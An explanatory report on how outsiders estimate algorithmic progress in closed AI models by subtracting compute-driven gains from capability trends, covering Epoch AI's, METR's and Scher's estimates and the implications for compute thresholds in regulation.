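# Estimating algorithmic progress in closed AI models from capability trends and training compute

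## What is being inferred, and why must it be inferred from outside?

Large AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, have improved for two broad reasons. Developers have trained them with more computing power, and they have learned to get more out of each unit of it by changing the model's design, its training data or the training method. Researchers call this growing efficiency algorithmic progress. It is hard to measure for any model, and hardest for the leading commercial ones, because their developers don't publish how large the models are or how much computing power went into them. Outsiders therefore infer it from how fast new models' test scores are rising. They subtract the part of that rise that extra computing power should explain and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress.

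### Compute, scaling laws and benchmarks

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The first stage, pre-training, is a long pass over a huge body of text. Post-training then includes the practice on problems that teaches recent models to reason at length before answering. Public compute figures usually cover only pre-training.

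According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5× a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Compute gets this much attention because of scaling laws. If a developer keeps the training recipe the same and enlarges the model and its data together, the model's loss (its average prediction error) falls along a smooth curve. A researcher can fit this curve to a handful of small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one. The curve flattens as compute grows, so researchers usually think in multiples of compute, such as ten times as much, rather than absolute amounts.

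Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but users and governments care more about how well it performs tasks. Evaluators measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, such as exam problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers.

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on how its developer releases it. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download them and count the parameters. Developers of open-weight models like these often describe the training data and compute as well. The developer of a closed model publishes no weights, size, training data or training compute. Customers send the model questions and get answers back.

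### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute and it scores 60 on some test. A year later, another developer reaches 60 with 25 units. The compute needed for that score has fallen to a quarter, so algorithmic progress over the year was 4×, even though the newer model scores no higher. This is equivalent to a halving time of six months.

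"Algorithmic" progress may include gains from better data. The 4× might come from a better network design or from cleaner, better-chosen training text, and the calculation cannot separate the two. For this reason, Anson Ho, who has worked on several of the main estimates, prefers the term "software progress" in a 2026 newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date, so it combines the two sources of improvement in one number. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute in the first year and 300 in the second, when its methods are four times as efficient. The second run is equivalent to 1,200 units of first-year compute. Training compute grew 3×, efficiency grew 4×, and effective compute grew 12×.

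The fall from 100 units to 25 is an example of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. One developer had already reached 60, and another then reached it with less compute. An analyst can measure this from each model's release date, score and compute.

Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the best capability achievable with a given compute budget. Suppose the 300-unit model scores 75, higher than any earlier model. To estimate how much of the gain came from new methods, the analyst needs to know what last year's methods would have scored with 300 units, but nobody trained that model.

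Hernandez and Brown (2020) ran into this difficulty when they defined effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They first considered asking what an elite team could have done in 2012 with a very large budget, but dropped the idea because nobody can observe the answer. Instead, they imagined that someone had "scaled up" the models of 2012 with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, but no new ideas. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that if someone had actually trained such a model, comparing a later model with it would measure catch-up progress. The usual workaround is to train a family of small models with the old methods and extrapolate their scaling law.

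Catch-up and frontier progress need not run at the same speed. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, lets developers match an existing capability with much less compute. It does little to help them surpass the best existing model. In Ho's example, the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation lets smaller runs approach the resulting model's level, but another run of 10²⁵ FLOP gets no further than before. Followers also benefit from knowing that something is possible. On the other side, Scher suggests that if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, better methods may be very valuable there, because the alternative is an enormous budget.

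### The first measurements

Hernandez and Brown, then both at OpenAI, started with image recognition. They measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet and a series of later designs, mostly from public code. For each, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass over the data and by the number of passes needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved roughly every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year.

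Even though every model was open, the measured gain depended on small choices. Changing the learning rate schedule often raised it by 2× to 4×. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the headline estimate from 44× to 30×.

The paper's best-known number is a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown got it by multiplying the 25× efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest AI experiments, which Hernandez and Dario Amodei had estimated in 2018. They called this calculation more speculative than the rest of their work, with reason, since it applies a rate from image recognition to the largest runs of the day, including systems that played Go and video games. They thought 25× was probably too low, and machine translation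 had improved 61× in three years. Their method also leaves out the advances that first made a capability possible. They thought that enlarging a 2013 game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat top Go players, could have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, turned to text. Instead of retraining old systems, they fitted a statistical model to scores that came mostly from published papers. They gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on three standard text collections, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. The score was perplexity, a simple transformation of the loss. Their starting point was a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed in 2022:

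L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that remains at any scale, and A, B, α and β are constants. The two fractions are the errors from finite model size and finite data.

Ho and colleagues modeled algorithmic progress by letting each parameter and each training token count for more over time. They replaced the parameter count, N, with an effective model size, N × e^(a × years since a reference date), and treated the number of training tokens, D, the same way with its own rate, b. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply, and a + b is the yearly growth rate of effective compute from better methods alone. The fit finds the rates that best explain why a 2022 model beats a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

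Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year, with an interval of about 1.8× to 6.3×, and most later writers round it to 3×. Extending the trend across 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of around 22,000× from algorithms, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. The researchers were wary of that extension because they never directly observed a gain even half that size.

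The estimate has not become more certain since. With updated data, the interval in Ho's 2026 newsletter is 1.5× to 64× a year. Ho also acknowledges that the fit wrongly assumes every laboratory has equally good methods on any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, which would put progress near 1.1× a year. The study covers only pre-training, so it does not measure the gains from reasoning training that came after its data end.

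### What closed models take away

Ho and colleagues' method needs each model's parameter count, dataset size, publication date and perplexity score on a standard text. Even among models that researchers had written up, only about 60% came with enough information to use. For a closed model, an outsider can count on having only the release date.

Outsiders use benchmark scores in place of perplexity, since anyone with access to the model can produce them, and estimates of training compute, pieced together from available clues, in place of parameters and data. Individual benchmarks stop being useful within a few years as models approach full marks, so analysts now tend to rely on two broader measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) bases its estimates on it. The time horizon, from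 the evaluator METR, is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes with 50% (or 80%) success.

The compute estimate is the weaker replacement. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind his company's Claude models. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some took considerably less. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that the leading laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. Sacks and McCandlish may not have been talking about the same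 models, but their figures differ by more than tenfold.

### Why a monitor wants the number

Governments have begun to write training compute into law because it is one of the few properties of a model they can define before anyone tests it. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, defined as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold like this works only as long as capable models need that much compute.

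How long that lasts depends on catch-up progress. Suppose a worrying capability first appears in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 3× a year, a developer can reproduce it with 10²⁵ FLOP after about 25 months. At 60× a year, the fastest rate that Barnett (2026) takes from the literature in *The Closing Window*, that takes about seven months. Barnett, who is also at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, writes that regulators who ban training above a compute limit have to keep lowering the limit, and that dangerous models eventually become trainable on clusters too small to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 and, at 3× a year, would take only about 1,000 two years later.

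*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that regulators would have to limit research compute very tightly to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

California's legislators anticipated some of this. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to advise them by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definition of a frontier model still reflects the technology. A good estimate of catch-up progress would be especially useful to the department for this.

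Frontier progress matters to a monitor for a different reason. It affects how soon models will do things that no model can do yet, and whether that could happen without a visible jump in spending. McCandlish says that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs grow little. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and McCandlish expects the change to bring in more of its own models than of most competitors'. He is better placed to know than any outsider, but he disclosed only a compute ceiling for most of one company's models in one year. Checking his claim about algorithms would require a compute figure for each model.

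## How does the subtraction work, step by step?

The calculation begins with an assumption about how a model's capability depends on the compute that went into training it:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and compute is training compute in FLOP. Because of the logarithm, multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability, so going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP adds as much as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The compute slope, k, sets how much it adds. The last term, b, is the quality of the developer's methods, which here means everything apart from compute that makes one model better than another, including the training data.

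Now compare the best model of one year with the best model of the next. The gain in capability has two parts:

yearly capability gain = k × ln(yearly compute growth) + yearly rise in b

Compute growth is a multiple, so it is 4.5 for a developer that uses 4.5 times as much compute as the year before. An outsider can observe the gain on the left and estimate the compute term on the right. Subtracting the compute term from the gain leaves the rise in b, the residual.

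The residual comes out in capability units, which mean little on their own. To convert it into compute, the analyst rearranges the first equation:

compute needed = exp((capability − b) / k)

If b rises while capability stays the same, the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(rise in b / k). That factor is the year's algorithmic progress. Substituting the residual for the rise in b gives the formula that outsiders use:

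algorithmic progress = exp(yearly capability gain / k) ÷ yearly compute growth

The exponential is the year's growth in effective compute. Dividing it by the growth in actual compute leaves the part that came from better methods. The algorithmic share, which is the residual as a fraction of the whole gain, follows from the same terms:

algorithmic share = 1 − k × ln(yearly compute growth) ÷ yearly capability gain

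The units of capability cancel out. Multiplying every score by 100 also makes k 100 times larger, so the ratio of the yearly gain to k stays the same. The result is very sensitive to that ratio, though, because it appears in an exponent.

Keeping k constant also means that better methods shift the whole line relating capability to log compute without changing its slope. Ho draws the shift this way in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* but warns that the picture is oversimplified. If the lines stay parallel, one number describes both how much compute a follower saves and how much capability a leader gains at a fixed budget. The method therefore assumes that catch-up progress and frontier progress run at the same speed.

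A developer can do a version of this calculation with its own data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it calculates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3×. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10× a year come from calculations like this. Outsiders don't have the scaling curve of a closed model, so they use a value of k from models whose developers publish more.

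### Borrowing a slope from open models

The fullest attempt is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They first built a capability scale covering several years, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to jointly estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50% on it, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

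The March 2023 release of GPT-4 scores 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. In data from 2023 onwards, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

To isolate k, Ho's team needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. Meta released each generation of Llama in several sizes, and the team had enough data on four models from each of three generations. Within each generation, they plotted capability against the log of training compute and took the slope of the fitted line. The slopes were 0.18 for the first Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168. At that average slope, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent pace.

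After estimating k, the team could compute b, which is capability minus k × ln(compute), for every model with a known or estimated training compute. Among the models that set a new capability record, excluding those the team considered distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k (0.168) and taking the exponential gives algorithmic progress of about 6× a year. The figures are consistent with each other. Subtracting 0.297 from the total capability gain of 0.55 a year leaves 0.253 from compute, which corresponds to compute growth of about 4.5× a year at the same k.

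The scores come from finished models, but the compute figures usually leave out post-training, so gains from post-training tend to end up in the residual.

Using each family's slope separately gives very different answers.

| Family supplying k | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Yearly algorithmic progress, most capable models | Yearly algorithmic progress, models with the highest b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
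| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |

The last column follows the models with the highest b at each date, meaning those that got the most out of their compute, even if others scored higher overall. Their b rose faster, and the central estimate for them is about 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

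The intervals in the table probably understate the uncertainty, because Ho's team calculated them from the trend in b and treated each family's k as exact. Each k is based on only four models.

The team trusts the Llama 3.1 figure least. Distillation could explain its low slope. If Meta had trained the smaller models on the largest one's outputs, they would score unusually well for their compute, which would flatten the line. But as far as the team knows, Meta did not do this, so they had no strong reason to exclude the Llama 3.1 models.

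Distilled models are hard to exclude because developers often don't disclose which models they distilled. Ho's team suggests that even OpenAI's o3, a record-setting reasoning model, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. The team repeated the analysis with distilled models included, which also let them add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with a slope of 0.15. The average slope was then 0.1625 and progress came to about 5× a year, so including distilled models made little difference.

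A bigger assumption is that a slope measured on Llama applies to GPT, Claude and Gemini. No outsider can check this. If a closed developer's training recipe gains more capability from each doubling of compute than Meta's did, the true k is higher than 0.168, and the calculation attributes to better methods some gains that came from compute.

### Two other ways to fit the same data

Twelve models from one company are thin evidence for such an important number, so Ho's team also estimated k from every model with a training compute estimate, regardless of recipe. This pooled slope was 0.22 (interval 0.19 to 0.24). With this slope, estimated progress is 2.7× a year among the most capable models (1.1× to 6.5×) and 3.5× a year among the models with the highest b (2.6× to 4.8×).

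The team expected this method to overstate k. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so a line drawn through models of all dates rises partly because of the methods. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the true slope is 0.168 and that every developer, all in step, multiplies its compute by 4.5 and gains 0.297 units from better methods each year. A line through these models would rise 0.55 units for every 4.5-fold increase in compute, a slope of about 0.37. With that slope, the formula gives algorithmic progress of 1×, or none, even though better methods supplied more than half of the gain. The actual pooled slope is well below 0.37, presumably because developers train models of very different sizes in the same year.

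The usual statistical remedy is to estimate the effects of compute and release date together, so that the date term captures the improvement in methods. Ho's team did this and found that capability rose by 0.37 units a year at fixed compute (0.29 to 0.46). They estimated algorithmic progress at about 20× a year (7× to 40×), which implies a slope of about 0.12.

The pooled line and this regression use much the same models but differ more than sevenfold at the capability frontier. Training compute and release date have risen together so closely that the data barely separate their effects. With compute growing 4.5× a year, a slope of 0.12 and a yearly rise in b of 0.37 give a total of 0.55 units a year, as do a slope of 0.22 and a rise in b of 0.22. The first pair implies progress of about 22× a year and the second 2.7×, but both fit the frontier trend equally well. Only models off the trend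 can help tell the pairs apart, such as a very large model built with old methods or a small one built with new methods. Many of the small models are distilled, which makes them hard to interpret.

Ho's team acknowledges that the regression has trouble separating the effect of compute from that of algorithmic progress, and treats the alternative fits as checks on the main result. They also tried tracking the lowest compute that reaches a given score, but trusted that method less. All of these point estimates are well above 1×, but they support the specific figure of 6× much less strongly.

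### The share is steadier than the multiplier

The effect of k is easiest to see with the other inputs held fixed. This example uses a capability gain of 0.55 units a year and compute growth of 4.5×, the middle of the 4× to 5× range that Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI reported in 2024. With k at 0.168, the gain divided by k is 3.27, and the exponential of that is about 26. A developer using last year's methods would therefore have needed about 26 times the compute to get this year's gain. The developer had only 4.5 times as much, so better methods account for the remaining factor of 5.9.

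| k | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly algorithmic progress | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 15.6× | 3.5× | 45% |
| 0.168 (average) | 26.4× | 5.9× | 54% |
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 97.8× | 21.7× | 67% |

Reducing k from 0.20 to 0.12 multiplies the implied progress by about six and raises the share credited to better methods by 22 percentage points. The effects differ because the multiplier depends exponentially on k, while the share depends on it linearly. An outsider who knows only that k lies in this range can say with some confidence that better methods produced about half to two-thirds of the recent gain, but can be much less certain about the yearly fall in compute requirements.

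The share is enough for some purposes, such as estimating how fast capability would rise if developers stopped increasing training compute. If their methods kept improving at the same rate, capability would still rise by 0.25 to 0.37 units a year. Whether methods would keep improving that fast without more compute is a separate dispute.

A regulator deciding when to revise a compute threshold needs to know the annual multiplier for algorithmic efficiency. At 3.5× a year, compute requirements fall tenfold in 22 months, but at 22× they fall that much in about nine months. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) also uses a rate of efficiency progress to model whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human researchers. Uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the model's answer, more than all the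 other inputs combined. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude.

The share holds steady against errors in k, but not against changes in the capability trend. In the best fit to the capability scores from Ho's team, the pace changes around April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. With k at 0.168 and compute growth still at 4.5×, the formula gives progress of 1.8× and a share of 28% before the change, and 13× and 63% after it. The change itself is uncertain, because the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

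The formula divides by compute growth, so if compute had grown 3× a year instead of 4.5×, every multiplier in the table would be 1.5 times as large.

### The same calculation with time horizons

METR's time horizon is a second capability trend to use in the formula. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model gets a fitted curve that predicts its chance of success on a task from the time a human expert needs. The model's time horizon is the expert time at which that chance is 50%. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

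Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute. Differentiating that relationship gives:

growth rate of horizon = elasticity × (growth rate of compute + growth rate of algorithms)

The growth rates are yearly changes in the natural log. The elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. This is the earlier equation, with the log of the time horizon as the measure of capability and the elasticity as k. The paper's forecasts also use a theory in which research compute drives new ideas, but the subtraction does not.

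Whitfill and colleagues estimated the elasticity from two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran METR's tasks directly on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope fitted all 30 data points well. It explained 91% of the variation left after they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level.

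Meta trained every size of Llama model on the same text, so the larger models had more parameters but no more data. To correct for this, the researchers then replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, according to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The fit improved to 95%, and the elasticity came to 0.454, which means that doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. A curve that let the elasticity fall as compute grows fitted slightly better, so 0.454 may be too high for the largest models.

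Finally, they combined this elasticity with METR's horizons and Epoch AI's compute estimates for the non-Chinese models in METR's data. The estimated growth rate of algorithms was 1.265 a year on the log scale (95% interval 0.667 to 3.614). Exponentiating gives 3.5× a year (1.9× to 37×). The interval is lopsided partly because the calculation divides by the elasticity, so underestimating the elasticity distorts the result more than overestimating it by the same amount. If compute grew 4.5× a year, the algorithmic share is 46%, with a range of 31% to 71%.

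Whitfill and colleagues note that 3.5× closely matches Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate from perplexity scores. The match is weaker support than it looks, because two of their inputs have opposite effects on the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts between the two capability measures, with the log of the time horizon rising by 3.69 for each capability unit. On that conversion, an elasticity of 0.454 equals a k of about 0.12, the low Llama 3.1 slope that gave 22× in the worked example. Whitfill and colleagues got a much lower answer because they used a slower capability trend. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, whereas 0.55 capability units a year converts to a doubling about every four months. Combining the seven-month trend with the average Llama slope would have given about 1.5×.

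The result therefore depends as much on the doubling time as on the slope. In the next table, only the doubling time varies, while the elasticity stays at 0.454 and compute growth at 4.5×.

| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Yearly growth in horizon | Yearly algorithmic progress | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 3.0× | 43% |
| 196 days | 3.6× | 3.8× | 47% |
| 131 days | 6.9× | 16× | 65% |
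| 4 months | 8.0× | 22× | 67% |
| 89 days | 17× | 120× | 76% |

The rows in days come from METR (2026), which published a revised set of tasks and new estimates in January 2026. METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. It rounds 196 days to seven months, which alone lowers the implied progress from 3.8× to 3.0×.

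The 131-day row is the most reasonable illustration of the recent pace because its period is long enough to contain a fair number of models. METR's interval for it is 107 to 161 days, which translates into progress of 7× to 41× a year. This is only an illustration, because the elasticity comes from open models of 2024 and the 4.5× growth in compute is an assumption about developers who publish no figures. In March 2026 METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. The 120× in the last row probably reflects inputs that don't belong together rather than a real fall of that size in compute requirements.

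More recent horizons are harder to use. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It repeated the warning in the full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The doubling time is nevertheless one of the firmer inputs. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But the exponential magnifies small changes, so lengthening or shortening a 131-day doubling time by 10% changes the implied progress from 16× to about 11× or about 25×, respectively.

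The elasticity may be less stable than the doubling time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the log of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR puts the two versions of GPT-4 it remeasured at about 4 minutes. If the Llama and Qwen models were in the same range, a little extra compute would have lengthened their horizons a lot, and the elasticity measured on them would be too high for models that now handle tasks of several hours. With an elasticity of 0.40 instead of 0.454, the 131-day doubling time would imply progress of about 28× a year.

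## What do we learn by holding the score or the compute fixed?

The compute slope, k, is the weakest input to the subtraction, but an analyst can avoid using it by measuring catch-up progress directly. The analyst picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and then adds each later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one had used. Fitting a straight line to the log of these models' training compute against their release dates gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

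Suppose a model reaches the score in January with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, another does so in July with 4 × 10²⁴, and a third the following January with 10²⁴. The compute needed has fallen 8× in a year. A model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in October would not affect this estimate, because another developer had already reached the score with less.

This calculation requires no assumption about how capability depends on compute. It does need a compute figure for every model on the line, so we can include a closed model only if someone has estimated its compute.

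### From 2× to 30,000× a year

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher fitted lines like these to models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He took compute figures from Epoch AI's database, corrected a few that he thought were wrong, and kept only those that Epoch labels "Confident" or "Likely". The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time was an average of ten widely used benchmarks. He fitted a separate line at five-point intervals on the index.

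| Index score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 16× |
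| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 6× |

Scher took a weighted mean of the lines' log slopes, which gave 57× a year, and rounded it to 60×. He chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to scores of 50 and above. The median of the twelve lines was 16× a year.

Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the line at a score of 45. Without that line, the same weights give a mean of about 25×, so the 60× in the title depends heavily on six models released within seven months. After also considering earlier research, Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

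The line at a score of 45 is steep partly because it covers a short period. The compute needed fell roughly 300-fold in just under seven months, and the yearly figure assumes the same pace for another five months. The line starts with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same score with much less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody found that much efficiency in a week. The two companies had different methods at the same time, and the fit treats the difference between them as a change over time.

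### What goes wrong when the models are a month apart

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a clearer example of this problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used around 5× less training compute. At that rate, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Ho's team cites the pair as a warning, since a careless analyst would record that rate as algorithmic progress.

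The same arithmetic magnifies errors in the compute estimates. If the estimate for one of two models is off by a factor of two, the yearly rate is off by a factor of about 4,000 when the models are a month apart, but only about 1.4 when they are two years apart. The longer lines in Scher's table are therefore more reliable. The three that cover more than two years, at scores of 5, 15 and 20, give rates between 9× and 16× a year.

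Long lines have a different problem at their starting points. The first model in Scher's data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 was GPT-4, which scored 21.5. Weaker models had reached the lowest of these scores earlier, but they lacked a compute estimate or an index score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3, but Epoch had no compute figure for it. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts with a much larger model than that score required, which makes the fall in compute look faster than it was. Scher gave the lowest scores less weight for this reason.

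Noise in the compute figures also pushes the lines downward, because each line tracks only the smallest figure so far. A model whose compute Epoch has badly underestimated will set a record, while one whose compute Epoch has overestimated usually drops out unless it was the first to reach a score.

### A check with two Qwen models

Scher also compared two Alibaba models whose compute he could work out himself. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. With a 10% allowance for post-training, the usual formula gives 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion × 1.1, or about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B when it reasoned before answering.

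That is an 11-fold fall in compute, or about 47× a year. The newer model also did better, so matching the older one might have taken even less compute. The same company trained both models, which avoids the problem with Grok 3 and Claude, but this is only one pair over less than a year.

The newer model produced about 60 million tokens on the index's questions, against 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that running it cost $38, compared with $3.40 for the older one. Some of the saving in training compute may therefore have come from using more compute to answer questions. However, the two models without post-training were also very close in capability on a different set of benchmarks, so reasoning can't explain the whole saving.

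### Scher and Shah

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, challenged the results in the comments on Scher's post. He argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were responsible for them. Many people believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A later developer can match such a model with less compute without having learned anything new since its release. Shah wanted separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

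Scher had already tested how much any single model affected the results. He removed each model on a line in turn, worked out which models would then set the records, and refitted the line. Llama 3.1-405B was not the most influential model on the only line it belonged to. Without Grok 3, the line at 45 still fell by more than 3,000× a year. In reply to Shah, he reran the analysis with both models removed. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×.

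Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, although he thought a drop from 57× to 44× was large for removing two models. The unchanged median is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it could hardly have moved. The two models affected only the lines at 25 and 45, and both lines stay well above the median without them.

Shah also objected to the spread of the results. Scher's runs produced yearly rates from 1.15× to 2.65 × 10¹⁶×, and the calculation can't produce a rate below 1× because compute records only ever fall. The largest number came from a run that included less certain compute estimates, including one for Grok 4, and Scher gave it no weight. But the spread is wide even in the more careful runs. The line at a score of 10 has only three models on it, and removing one of them can change the yearly rate to as little as 1.15× or as much as about ten million×.

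Scher conceded that no particular number was reliable, but argued that nearly all of them were above the 3× he had previously believed. In his main table, eleven of the twelve lines exceed 5×. With only the "Confident" compute estimates, three of twelve are about 3× or less, and the median is 13×. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, but thought Scher's figures were too high because developers increasingly train for benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models reason at length before answering.

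Scher and Shah also discussed the closed models missing from the data. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model to reach Grok 3's level, and it plausibly used less compute, but Scher had no good estimate for it. If it did use less, leaving it out made the line for a score of 45 start too high and fall too fast. Leaving out a closed model that reached an old score late, with very little compute, makes the line too flat instead. Shah expected this second effect to be more common, so that the true rate would be higher than the estimate.

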